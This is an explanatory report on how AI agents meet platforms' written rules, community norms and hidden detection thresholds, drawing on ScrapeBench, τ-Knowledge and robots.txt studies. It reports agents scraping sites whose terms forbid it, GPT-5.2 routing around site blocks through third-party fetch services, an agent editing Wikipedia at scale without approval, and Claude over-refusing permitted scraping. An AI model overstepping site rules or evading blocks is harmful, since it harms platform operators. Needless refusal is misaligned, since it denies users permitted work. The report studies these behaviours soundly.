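# How AI agents should learn and respect the implicit rules of the platforms they act on

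## The three kinds of rule an agent meets on a platform

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on websites or software for a user, by clicking, typing, fetching pages or calling tools. A platform is a website or online service, such as a marketplace, discussion forum, encyclopedia or search engine, whose operator or community sets rules for its users. Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) reports that millions of people already use agents for chores such as booking flights or hunting for a particular item. These agents work on platforms whose rules nobody has explained to them. Platforms wrote most of those rules for people or for much simpler programs, and left some unwritten.

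The line between a chatbot and an agent is a matter of judgment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, use tools to change things rather than only reply, and handle vague instructions. The threshold for showing that a product could pursue a goal was fairly low, at three tool calls without step-by-step guidance.

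Suppose a small shop sells parts for model railways. Its owner asks an agent to check the prices of ten competitors, answer questions in a hobby forum, and publish fifty product pages on both the shop's own website and a marketplace where it has an account. These are legitimate tasks that a new employee might be given, but each is subject to someone else's rules. Even the pages on the shop's own site are subject to search engines' rules, because the owner wants them to appear in search results.

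### How an agent reaches a platform

The agent can use the platform through a browser, loading pages and clicking buttons as a visitor would. It can also use the platform's official programming interface (API), which lets a program send structured requests and get structured data back. Either way, it may act inside the owner's account, so its posts and listings appear under the shop's name.

The route matters because an API has many of its rules built in. A disallowed request fails, and the documentation usually lists what will work. In a browser, nearly every button works, including those meant only for humans. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that website owners have no standard way to tell an agent, for instance, that it may look up available seats on a flight but must not pay for one without a human's approval. Many owners therefore block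 all the automation they can detect, and where agents aren't blocked, they have to guess what is allowed.

Platforms often cannot tell who is visiting, either. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, only 7 of the 30 products published stable identifying details that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. So when the shop's agent opens a competitor's page, the competitor may mistake it for a customer.

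### Written rules, community norms and detection rules

A **written rule** is a rule that the platform publishes. The main source is the terms of service, the contract that a platform offers its users, but help pages and files meant for machines also contain written rules. One such file, robots.txt, lists what automated visitors may fetch. The operator's lawyers and policy staff draft the rules, and the operator enforces them by deleting content, closing accounts, blocking visitors and occasionally suing. A common written rule forbids scraping, the automated collection of a website's content. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) sorted 1,895 popular websites by their terms and robots.txt files and found that 1,626 explicitly ban scraping.

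A newcomer learns a written rule by reading it, which is harder when the rule is vague. Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues (2022), in *Not all who are bots are evil*, compared how nine platforms governed automated accounts in 2020 and 2021. Twitter asked that automated activity respect what users expect, and Slack asked developers to exercise good judgement. An agent can read such a rule and still not know what users expect. Almost every platform also has terms of service, but the lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned write in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that these may not bind a user who never saw them if the agent cannot form a contract for that user. They suggest that agents pause and show the terms to the human.

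A **community norm** is an expectation that the members of a platform share and enforce, whether or not anyone has written it down. Members create norms mostly by reacting to each other, and regulars can see norms that outsiders often miss. Enforcement ranges from a cold reply or a downvote to removal by a moderator. Newcomers learn the norms by watching others and making mistakes.

In February 2026, an agent's account submitted a minor performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the submission (Willison, 2026). The label was public and, taken literally, invited anybody, but the maintainers used it to reserve small tasks for human beginners who were learning how to contribute, so a fast and competent solution from a machine defeated the purpose. Current models are weak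 at picking up norms like this from the reactions of others. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated communities, and the best one finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials.

A **detection rule** is a signal or threshold that an anti-abuse system uses to flag accounts or pages. The platform's engineers set it, and usually nobody outside the company can see it. Enforcement is often automatic. Makhortykh and colleagues quote a Twitter employee explaining the secrecy to a developer who had asked what the limits were. The employee said that fixed and known limits would make it easier for bad actors to stay just inside them.

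That leaves an honest newcomer to learn a detection rule by triggering it. In October 2026 Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 new listings quickly appeared on his eBay profile. According to Gazetteer SF, eBay removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account. It warned him by email that someone might have got in without his permission and suggested that he run antivirus software. The email did not mention a limit on listings, so Wennerberg could infer that the burst had looked suspicious but not how many listings per hour would have been allowed. The shop's fifty product pages could easily trigger the same response. An agent that is refused by a website has the same problem. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) observes that agents today have to attempt access and then interpret the failures, and a failure may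 mean a ban, a fault or a mistake. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, lists being wrongly detected as a scraper among the reasons agents get blocked.

The shop's three jobs involve all three kinds of rule. The table below gives likely examples, though an outsider can only guess at the entries in the last column.

| Job | Written rules | Community norms | Detection rules |
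|---|---|---|---|
| Check ten competitors' prices | Bans on scraping in each competitor's terms; robots.txt | Not overloading a small site | Pages fetched per minute; signs of an automated browser |
| Answer questions in the forum | The forum's terms; any duty to label automated accounts | How much self-promotion members tolerate; whether they want answers from AI | Posting speed; a new account repeating one link |
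| Publish fifty product pages | The marketplace's listing policy; search engines' spam policies | What other sellers and buyers accept as a fair description | Listings per hour; near-identical text |

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Wikipedia's volunteers write their own policies, so a rule there can be both published and communal. Much the same is true of Reddit's forums. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) found that the forums' own rules depend on the particular community. Makhortykh and colleagues divide the rules somewhat differently, into policies, technical mechanisms and informal practices. Their technical mechanisms include both published rate limits and spam filters that nobody outside the platform can inspect. For an agent trying to behave well, the difference between rules it can read and rules it can't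 matters most, because it determines whether reading can help at all.

Reddit's 2026 policy on bots shows all three kinds of rule on one platform. Across the site, developers can register automated accounts and get an "App" label, and automated accounts that Reddit detects without the label face restrictions or bans, according to Social Media Today. Reddit's own policies allow people to use AI to write posts, but a forum's moderators may not, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. An account that seems "fishy", for example because it posts very quickly, may have to prove that a human is behind it. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The shop's agent could fully comply with the published policy and still annoy a moderator or trigger the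 human verification check.

### How agents differ from human newcomers

Human newcomers face the same rules and usually manage by starting slowly and adjusting when someone corrects them. Several things about agents disrupt this process.

An agent can work much faster than a person. An employee needs days to type up fifty product pages, so if the marketplace objects to the third, the employee can still change the other forty-seven. An agent may finish all fifty before the first objection arrives. Acts that are harmless in small numbers can also do harm in large ones. A person who looks up ten prices does a competitor no harm, but thousands of agents doing so every hour can strain a small server. Agents need not be fast, however. In March 2026 an agent edited Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* says that the agent kept to a human pace, which the site's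 defences against older bots were not built to catch. But the agent wrote on its own blog, as quoted by Gizmodo, that it had been "editing at scale" without having filed for approval, and that its block was fair.

In that case, after volunteers flagged the account's writing, it posted a notice on its user page saying that an AI agent operated it. This disclosure met one expectation, but editors still blocked the account because Wikipedia forbids using AI to generate new articles from scratch and requires approval for bots. The editors disagreed about how far their older rule against "bot-like editing" covered agents, so a newcomer could hardly have worked it out alone.

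Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on a few similar models will share their failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from leaderboard tests, not questions of forum etiquette, so it may not carry over, but the tendency is still worrying. A hobbyist who misreads a forum's rule on self-promotion leaves the moderators one post to remove, but if the agents of several hundred shops misread it in the same way, the moderators face several hundred similar posts. These will look like an organised campaign even though no shop has heard of the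 others.

Forgetting may be the problem that irritates moderators most. A model starts each session with only the text that its user or its software supplies. Unless the product saves notes, an agent that the forum corrects on Monday will have lost the correction by Tuesday and will repeat the offence, which looks like defiance to the moderators.

Finally, platform rules change after a model's training ends. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November 2026 United Airlines published new terms that let search engines index its public pages but require written permission for AI agents. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026), from the same month, describes news publishers that now block bots by default, at a time when bot traffic rivals traffic from human readers. A model trained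 before then cannot have learned these rules in training. A human newcomer usually knows that they don't know the rules, but an agent may have learned last year's terms and apply them with full confidence.

### Two ways to fail

An agent can err by breaking a rule or by refusing to do something the rules allow. If the shop's agent scrapes the site of a competitor who forbids it, this harms the competitor, and may also harm the shop if the competitor finds out. The shop's owner needlessly loses a useful service if the agent won't check prices on a site that allows it. These refusals are easy to overlook because no platform operator complains about them.

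An agent's compliance rate is the share of forbidden tasks it declines, and its over-refusal rate is the share of permitted tasks it declines. If six of the ten competitors forbid scraping, an agent that declines to scrape three of those six and one of the other four has a compliance rate of 50% and an over-refusal rate of 25%.

Neither rate means much without the other, because an agent that refuses everything scores 100% for both compliance and over-refusal. Most of the agents that Imperial and colleagues tested complied on fewer than 5% of the sites with a ban when simply told to scrape, while Claude Opus 4.6, when told to ignore the terms, refused on 98.5% of the sites without a ban. The rates also don't measure motives. *ScrapeBench* counts an agent that reads the terms carefully and then scrapes anyway as a violator, and one that declines out of blanket caution as compliant.

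Calculating either rate requires knowing what the platform forbids in each task. A careful reader can usually learn this from written rules. For community norms, a researcher has to ask the members or, as Li and colleagues did, invent a community and its norms. Detection rules don't provide this information, because a threshold of so many listings per hour is a way of spotting abuse, and an account can cross it without doing anything the platform prohibits. When an anti-abuse system flags an honest account or site as abusive, the error is the platform's and is called a false positive.

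## Reading the terms of service before acting

The most direct way for an agent to learn a platform's written rules is to read them. Before the railway shop's agent checks a competitor's prices, it could open the competitor's terms of service, look for a clause on automated access, and stop if the clause forbids what the owner wants. This takes five steps: finding the right document, fetching it, picking out the relevant clause, applying it to the task, and acting on the conclusion. A failure at any step spoils the result, and the competitor can't tell which step failed, because it sees the same forbidden automated visit whether the agent never opened the terms or read them and went ahead.

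ScrapeBench provides the most detailed evidence on these steps, because Imperial and colleagues recorded which pages each agent fetched and what it finally did.

### How ScrapeBench tests agents

The researchers began with the 3,000 websites that Chrome users visited most, according to a February 2026 list. They dropped adult sites, sites mainly in languages other than English and sites they could not reach from the United States, which left 1,895. They counted a site as forbidding scraping if either its terms or its robots.txt did. By this measure, 1,626 sites forbade scraping and 269 did not. The researchers checked a 15% sample by hand and agreed with about 98% of the automatic labels.

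In each trial, researchers told a model to scrape a site's landing page and let it use a web-fetching tool up to five times. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.5. The instruction came in eight versions, the plainest of which gave only the task. Four others added a hint that most sites have policies on scraping, an instruction to comply with those policies, links to the site's terms of service and robots.txt, or the text of both documents. Two more combined the text with either an instruction to comply or a warning about breach of contract and computer-misuse law. The last told the agent to ignore the documents. Fetching any page of the site other than the terms or robots.txt counted as scraping.

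For comparison, 180 people in the United States made the same decision through a web page. Each saw 15 sites, one at a time, and pressed a button to scrape the site or leave it alone. The button only displayed a saved copy, so nobody scraped anything. Participants got the plain instruction, the version with links or the version with the legal warning. Each person saw either only sites with a ban or only sites without one.

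### Compliance under different instructions

The table shows how often the agents and the human participants declined to scrape a site that forbids it.

| | Plain instruction | Links to both documents | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
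| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Human participants | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

Reminding an agent that rules exist had almost no effect, and no model complied on more than 5.7% of the sites. Instructing the agent to comply raised the rate to 40.1% for Claude and 26.8% for Gemini. Compliance rose most when the researchers pasted the documents into the prompt. Even without an instruction to obey them, Claude complied on 83.6% of the sites, Gemini on 75.2% and GPT-5.2 on 73.9%.

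Few users will paste a site's terms into their prompt. A shop owner types something close to the plain instruction, without knowing that a competitor's terms matter or where to find them. Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers could do this instead, for instance through the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The software around the model could also fetch the terms and insert them. This would be cheap. The researchers capped the pasted terms at 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At the prices they list for February 2026, reading that much text cost about 4 cents with GPT-5.2 and 13 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, and most sites' terms are shorter.

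However, once the documents were in the prompt, Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Grok almost stopped checking the live versions. With the legal warning, each fetched the terms from the site in fewer than 3% of trials, even though the prompt included the link. Anyone who can put text into the prompt could therefore give these agents false or outdated terms, and the agents would rarely notice.

### Where the chain breaks

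An agent looking for rules on scraping should check both robots.txt and the terms of service, but many check only robots.txt. Among the 1,626 sites with a ban, 1,024 have it only in their terms, 101 only in robots.txt, and 501 in both. The paper doesn't work out what an agent would miss by reading just one of them, but from these counts, it would miss 63% of the bans if it read only robots.txt and 6% if it read only the terms. So if the shop's agent has time for one document, it should read the terms.

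The terms can be hard to locate. Imperial and colleagues print four transcripts in which Claude received links to both documents, but the terms link didn't lead to the site's general terms of use in any of them. Microsoft's led to a page about recycling, the US National Institutes of Health's to a page about congressional hearings, and Adobe's to the licence for its stock images. The link for Budget, the car rental company, redirected to a privacy notice. Imperial and colleagues selected these four transcripts, so the examples don't show how many of the links were wrong overall.

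In two of the transcripts, Claude made opposite decisions about sites whose terms it had not read. On Microsoft's site, it noticed that it had been sent to the wrong page, found nothing in robots.txt against fetching the landing page, and scraped it. On Budget's site, it looked for the real terms, reached a page whose text did not load, and declined out of caution. The benchmark counted both decisions as errors, because Microsoft's terms ban scraping and Budget's do not. In either case, it might have been better to tell the user that the terms were unavailable and ask what to do, but the benchmark has no category for that response.

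Fetching fails for technical reasons too. About 30% of the sites use protection services that block automated visitors from every page, including the terms, so even an agent that tries to read the rules is refused. The researchers had to open those terms by hand in a browser. Some agents used indirect routes, such as GPT-5.2, which retrieved content from 409 sites through third-party services that fetch pages on request, in some cases after the site had blocked it. This is arguably worse than a direct request for a platform that is trying to control who visits, because the platform sees the service and not the agent.

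When the benchmark gave GPT-5.2 links, the agent fetched robots.txt in 100% of trials and the terms in 82.8%, yet complied on only 14.2% of the sites with a ban. It may have missed some bans because the fetching tool cut every page off after 8,000 characters, while terms supplied as pasted text could run to 100,000. This cutoff probably explains much of the rise in compliance from 14.2% with links to 73.9% with pasted text. The agent was still at fault, because the tool marked each shortened page and gave its original length, so GPT-5.2 could have known that it had read only the beginning.

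Missing text can't explain all of the noncompliance. According to the benchmark's labels, 602 sites have a ban in robots.txt, a file that is usually short. GPT-5.2 complied on 14.2% of 1,626 sites, which means it declined to scrape about 231. Even if all 231 had a ban in robots.txt, GPT-5.2 fetched the file and then scraped anyway on about 370 other sites with a ban. This may be partly because the researchers counted a robots.txt file as a ban if it named any AI company's crawler. A file that shuts out only Anthropic's ClaudeBot does not obviously apply to an agent that runs on GPT-5.2, and the test agents identified themselves to websites as an academic research bot.

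The agents' own explanations suggest that they go wrong when picking out a clause and applying it. Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations, equally divided among the six models and the seven versions of the instruction that don't tell the agent to ignore the rules. Of the 535 violations for which the agent gave a reason, 69.7% involved the agent arguing that robots.txt permitted scraping and disregarding the terms. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as allowing it. In only 0.9% did the agent treat the terms as not legally binding. The researchers conclude that agents mostly misinterpret the rules and rarely reject them. This is plausible, but the agents gave no reason for the other 725 violations, and a model's stated reason is not always what drove its decision.

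Some of the supposed misreadings are also debatable. The labelling instructions treated a ban on copying, reproducing or distributing content as a ban on scraping, even where the terms never mention scraping or bots. Lawyers could defend that reading because scraping makes a copy. But browsers also copy every page they display, so it is not absurd for an agent to conclude that such a clause allows it to fetch one public page.

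Qwen3 Max is the clearest case of a model failing at the last step, following the rules. With both documents pasted in, it didn't have to find or fetch anything, but it still scraped 97.1% of the sites that forbid scraping, so better retrieval would do little for such a model. The legal warning raised its compliance to only 13.8%.

### Telling the two kinds of site apart

An agent that always refuses is right 86% of the time in this sample, because 86% of the sites have a ban.

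Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the compliance rate corrects for this. The result is how many percentage points more likely an agent is to decline a forbidden site than a permitted one. Statisticians use the same subtraction, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests. An agent that always refuses, never refuses or decides by coin toss scores zero, and one that tells the two kinds of site apart perfectly scores 100. Imperial and colleagues report the two rates separately, and the last column below gives the difference between them.

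| | Instruction | Compliance | Over-refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Told to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Told to ignore the documents | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Told to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Told to ignore the documents | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |
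| Humans | Plain | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| Humans | Links | 57.3% | 42.8% | 14.5 |
| Humans | Legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

Claude's compliance rate was highest, at 99.7%, when it was told to ignore the terms of service, but this was also its worst performance. It refused nearly every request, and the researchers found from its replies that it hadn't considered whether the particular site banned scraping. The wording of the request seems to have triggered the refusals. This is defensible, since a user who says the rules don't matter gives the agent a reason for suspicion, but the refusals protected nobody when the site allowed scraping.

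When given the text of the terms of service, both Claude and Gemini distinguished forbidden sites from permitted ones well. They declined far more of the forbidden sites than when simply told to comply, and refused fewer of the permitted ones. So an agent that has the rules can be both stricter and more useful. A general instruction to be careful has a weaker effect because the agent still has to guess which sites it applies to.

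Imperial and colleagues describe human compliance as comparable to that of the agents, although with the plain instruction people declined about half of the forbidden sites and most agents declined almost none. Much of the human refusal was general wariness, since people also declined 38.9% of the permitted sites. The gap between the two rates was only 10 points, where refusing at random would give zero, and even with the legal warning it reached only 19.3 points. The rise in refusals of permitted sites from 38.9% to 45.8% was not statistically significant.

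People opened the documents less often than the agents did. With links available, they looked at the terms in 38.9% of decisions on forbidden sites. Those who looked complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't. The researchers take this to mean that people act on what they read. It could equally be that cautious people both read terms and avoid scraping, since participants weren't randomly assigned to read them. Participants also had little at stake because they received nine dollars whatever they chose, while someone who urgently needs a competitor's prices has a motive to scrape them anyway.

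### Limits of the test

The benchmark counts a single visit to a landing page as scraping. Many of the clauses the labels are based on concern harvesting or data mining, which suggests that their drafters were mainly worried about bulk collection. An agent that fetches one page when told to "scrape" it might well refuse to copy an entire catalogue. The result could also overstate how well agents follow the rules, because the word "scrape" strongly hints that the task may be against them. That hint is missing when a shop owner asks for "the price of a 12-volt controller".

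ScrapeBench also excludes every site with conditional rules, such as terms that allow scraping for non-commercial or educational purposes or in return for attribution. This made scoring possible, but it removed the cases where a clause is hardest to apply. Suppose a hobby site allows automated access for personal use. A collector's agent may then compare prices there but the shop's agent may not, even though they send identical requests. An agent therefore has to know about its user as well as the rule, and ScrapeBench provides no evidence on whether agents can apply rules this way.

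Each model had only one trial per site and instruction, and the models are no longer current. The research organisation Epoch AI dates Claude Opus 4.6 to February 2026, and Anthropic followed it with Opus 4.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. By November the leading entries on Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* were Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models are probably better at finding a clause in a long contract, but they may not be more inclined to obey it when the user has asked for something else.

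### Agents that work from an operator's policy documents

Other benchmarks test how well agents read rules when following them is part of the job. The agent works for the company that wrote the rules, typically in customer service, so no user is pressing it to break them. This makes it easier to attribute failures to mistakes in reading and reasoning.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of these tests for retrieval. It simulates a bank with 698 documents on its products, procedures and internal policies, and an agent has to help a simulated customer. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask to freeze a card when the bank's policy requires the agent to cancel it. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions each. Some actions require tools that the agent can discover only by finding the document that mentions them. The agent passes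 a task if the bank's records end up exactly as they should.

Shi and colleagues varied how the agent got the documents, which helps separate the difficulty of finding the right text from the difficulty of using it. With no documents, agents passed about 2% of the tasks. When they could search the collection, the best result was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2. When they were given exactly the documents each task needed, the best result was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 24.7% by searching. Claude therefore gained 15 points from having the right documents but still failed about six tasks in ten. Not all of those failures come from misreading the rules, since an agent has many chances to make an ordinary mistake in a sequence of nine or ten actions. But a good share of the difficulty clearly comes after the agent has the right text.

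In ScrapeBench, by contrast, pasting in the documents nearly solved the problem for the better models, because a scraping ban is normally one clause that settles the matter. The bank's rules interact. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first, but many agents took the requests in the order the customer made them. When the researchers put all 698 documents into the prompt, the best models passed only about 12% of the tasks, fewer than they passed by searching. An agent that lists railway parts on a large marketplace faces a problem more like the bank tasks than ScrapeBench, because rules on product categories, photographs, returns and shipping may all apply to one listing.

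The most common error Shi and colleagues describe, at about 23% of failures, was inefficient searching combined with unwarranted assumptions. For example, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumes the question is about credit cards and never looks at the other accounts. In about 4% of failures, the agent believed a customer's false claim, such as that the bank had already approved a dispute, without checking the records. An agent on a public platform could make the same mistake if its user tells it that the site's owner has given permission.

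Scores have risen quickly. In May 2026 Sierra, the company behind the test, reported in *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks on the first attempt but only 20.6% in all four attempts. By December the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so some of the rise since May may reflect a different set-up.

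Sierra also found that the weakest agents searched once at the start and then relied on those results, while the strongest went back to the documents whenever the conversation brought up something new, such as a customer who had become angry or mentioned a medical emergency. The strongest agents still needed fewer searches in total because their queries were more precise. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. This suggests that reading a marketplace's terms once, before the first listing, isn't enough for the shop's agent. If the owner asks halfway through for a discount code in every description, the agent should check the terms for a rule about discount codes.

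An agent that knows the rules can still break them, especially when several apply at once. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 375 tasks in three business applications, including the back office of an online shop. The tasks came with 3,057 rules in total, such as a requirement to ask the user before deleting a record. The agent had the applicable rules in view at every step. On average, the three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. They completed 18.2% of the tasks without a violation when one rule applied, but only 7.1% when five or more did. The overall completion rate, including tasks with violations, hardly changed with the number of rules.

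The absolute numbers are out of date, since all three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The decline with the number of rules is likely to persist in newer models, because small error rates compound. An agent that keeps any single rule 90% of the time will keep all ten of a set only about 35% of the time, if its slips are independent. Levy and colleagues also found that WebVoyager, the agent with the smallest gap between completed tasks and rule-abiding ones, was the least capable. Its gap was small because it seldom got far enough into a task to have a chance to break a rule.

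Recent agents do much better when the rules come with the task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Cao (2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks and counted a success only if the agent passed every check, including checks on its actions and on records it had to leave alone. The systems succeeded on between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, so even the best failed about one in six. These tasks differ too much from the bank's for a direct comparison.

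In all these tests, the documents contain the rules. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) leaves some of them out. An agent plays a consultant who has to write the operating policy for a retailer's customer-support agent, working from old emails, case transcripts and copies of web pages. Some of these records contradict each other, and a few rules are known only to the retailer's simulated head of support, so the consultant has to ask for them. Platforms also have unwritten and contradictory rules, but an agent that arrives as an ordinary visitor rarely has anyone to ask.

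## Policy files that platforms write for agents

A platform can also publish its rules in a policy file, a machine-readable file that states what automated visitors may do. In ScrapeBench, agents made most of their mistakes in finding and interpreting the relevant clause, and a good policy file would make both steps easy. But the file only helps with rules that fit its format, and very few rules fit robots.txt, the format most sites use.

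### What robots.txt can express

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994 as a way for websites to direct crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and download what they find. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification in 2022. The railway shop's hobby forum might use this file:

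```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/help/
Crawl-delay: 10
```

A crawler looks for a group of rules under its own name and follows only that group. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, therefore has to stay off the whole forum. A crawler without its own group follows the one marked with an asterisk, so it may fetch the threads but not the members' profiles. When two rules match an address, the longer one applies, which keeps the help pages open. In the last line, the forum asks crawlers to wait ten seconds between requests. This instruction isn't part of the standard, and only some crawlers support it.

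Each access rule in robots.txt combines a visitor's name, part of an address, and either "allow" or "disallow". These rules can't express "you may read but not post", because people usually read a thread and reply to it on the same page. Even if the reply form sends its text to a separate address that the forum can disallow, an agent working in a browser clicks the button without looking up that address. The rules also can't express "ask a human before paying", because the format has no way to state a condition. Chowdhury (2026) adds in *terms.txt* that a site can't use robots.txt to set a price, to distinguish training from answering a live question, or to verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really comes from OpenAI.

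### How often bots obey it

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a busy website at Duke, their university. Every two weeks, they replaced its robots.txt file with a stricter one. The original restricted almost nothing. The second version specified a 30-second wait between requests, the third allowed most bots to access only one section of the site, and the last disallowed most bots entirely. The table shows the share of requests that followed each rule.

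| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI training-data crawlers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Search-optimisation crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| All types, including others | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey strict rules less than lenient ones. That is probably right, but the way they measured compliance exaggerates the difference. Many bots already waited 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and a bot that made a single request counted as complying. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests. Bots that obey a full ban make few requests, so disobedient bots dominate the average for that rule.

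Compliance varied widely between bots. Under the full ban, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot requested only robots.txt. Apple says that its Applebot respects the file, but only 4.3% of Applebot's requests complied. Some of the noncompliant bots may be impostors, since operators can give a bot any name. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier, smaller study in which all six AI bots whose operators had promised to obey did so. The best-known AI companies' crawlers seem fairly reliable, but sites can't rely on other bots to obey robots.txt.

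During the last two versions of the experiment, 15 of 47 bots never fetched the file. Across other sites that the researchers monitored, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. The usual standard is once a day, so a platform that changes a rule may wait a long time before these bots read the new version.

The row on headless browsers, which are ordinary browsers running without a window, is worrying because browser agents often use them. The figures show that obeying robots.txt isn't built into browser software, so an agent's developer has to add it. They don't measure how agents themselves behave, because most of the headless browsers in this study were probably undeclared scrapers.

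### Fetches that a user asked for

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when an agent fetches a page in response to a user's request. Google says that its common crawlers always respect the file for automatic crawls, but that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a person requested the fetch. OpenAI similarly says that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the name under which ChatGPT opens pages for its users, because a user initiates these visits. This was a change of policy. Kim and colleagues had listed ChatGPT-User among the bots whose operators promised to obey robots.txt, and PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI later removed the wording that had covered ChatGPT-User.

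By contrast, Anthropic promises that its equivalent, Claude-User, honours robots.txt and will not retrieve pages from a site that disallows it in response to a user's question. Willison (2025) found in early experiments that it appeared to obey. The promise covers Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers, and the company documents the browsers it hosts for Claude separately.

The case for letting agents ignore robots.txt compares them to browsers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, someone who types an address into Chrome gets the page regardless of robots.txt, and an agent does the same job for the same person. The exemption also covers tools such as Google Read Aloud, which turns text into speech. If Read Aloud obeyed rules meant for crawlers, people who rely on it would lose access to pages that everyone else can open.

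This comparison works well when the shop's owner gives the agent the address of one product page. It works less well when the owner asks for ten competitors' prices every morning and the agent chooses the sites and follows links through their catalogues. Nobody typed in those addresses, and the competitors' servers get as much traffic as a small crawler would send. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites network data showing that crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. As a reasonable compromise, an agent could open any page its user names but follow robots.txt for pages it finds itself.

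For now, the same line in robots.txt has different effects depending on who made the agent. If a forum's robots.txt disallows all agents, Claude-User will stay out, but Google's fetchers won't, and ChatGPT-User might not.

### Permissions for actions

A platform that wants to regulate clicking and posting needs another format. Marro and colleagues proposed one, `agent-permissions.json`, in January 2026. A site puts the file at a fixed address, under `/.well-known/`, so an agent doesn't have to search for it as it does for terms of service. Any page can also link to its own version, which overrides the general one.

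The file has four parts. The first contains metadata, such as the date of the last update. The second contains resource rules, each governing one kind of interaction with certain elements of a page. Each rule has a verb that names the interaction, such as reading content, clicking an element or submitting a form. It also has a selector that identifies the elements, written in the notation web designers use to style them. For example, `#reply` means the element labelled "reply" in the page's code. A flag allows or forbids the interaction, and optional modifiers add conditions, such as a rate limit, permitted hours or confirmation by a human.

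The third part, action guidelines, covers conduct that can't be tied to a single button, such as impersonating an administrator. Each guideline pairs MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT with a sentence in plain language, sometimes with exceptions. The fourth part points to the site's APIs, which Marro and colleagues want agents to use where possible because APIs are more reliable than web pages.

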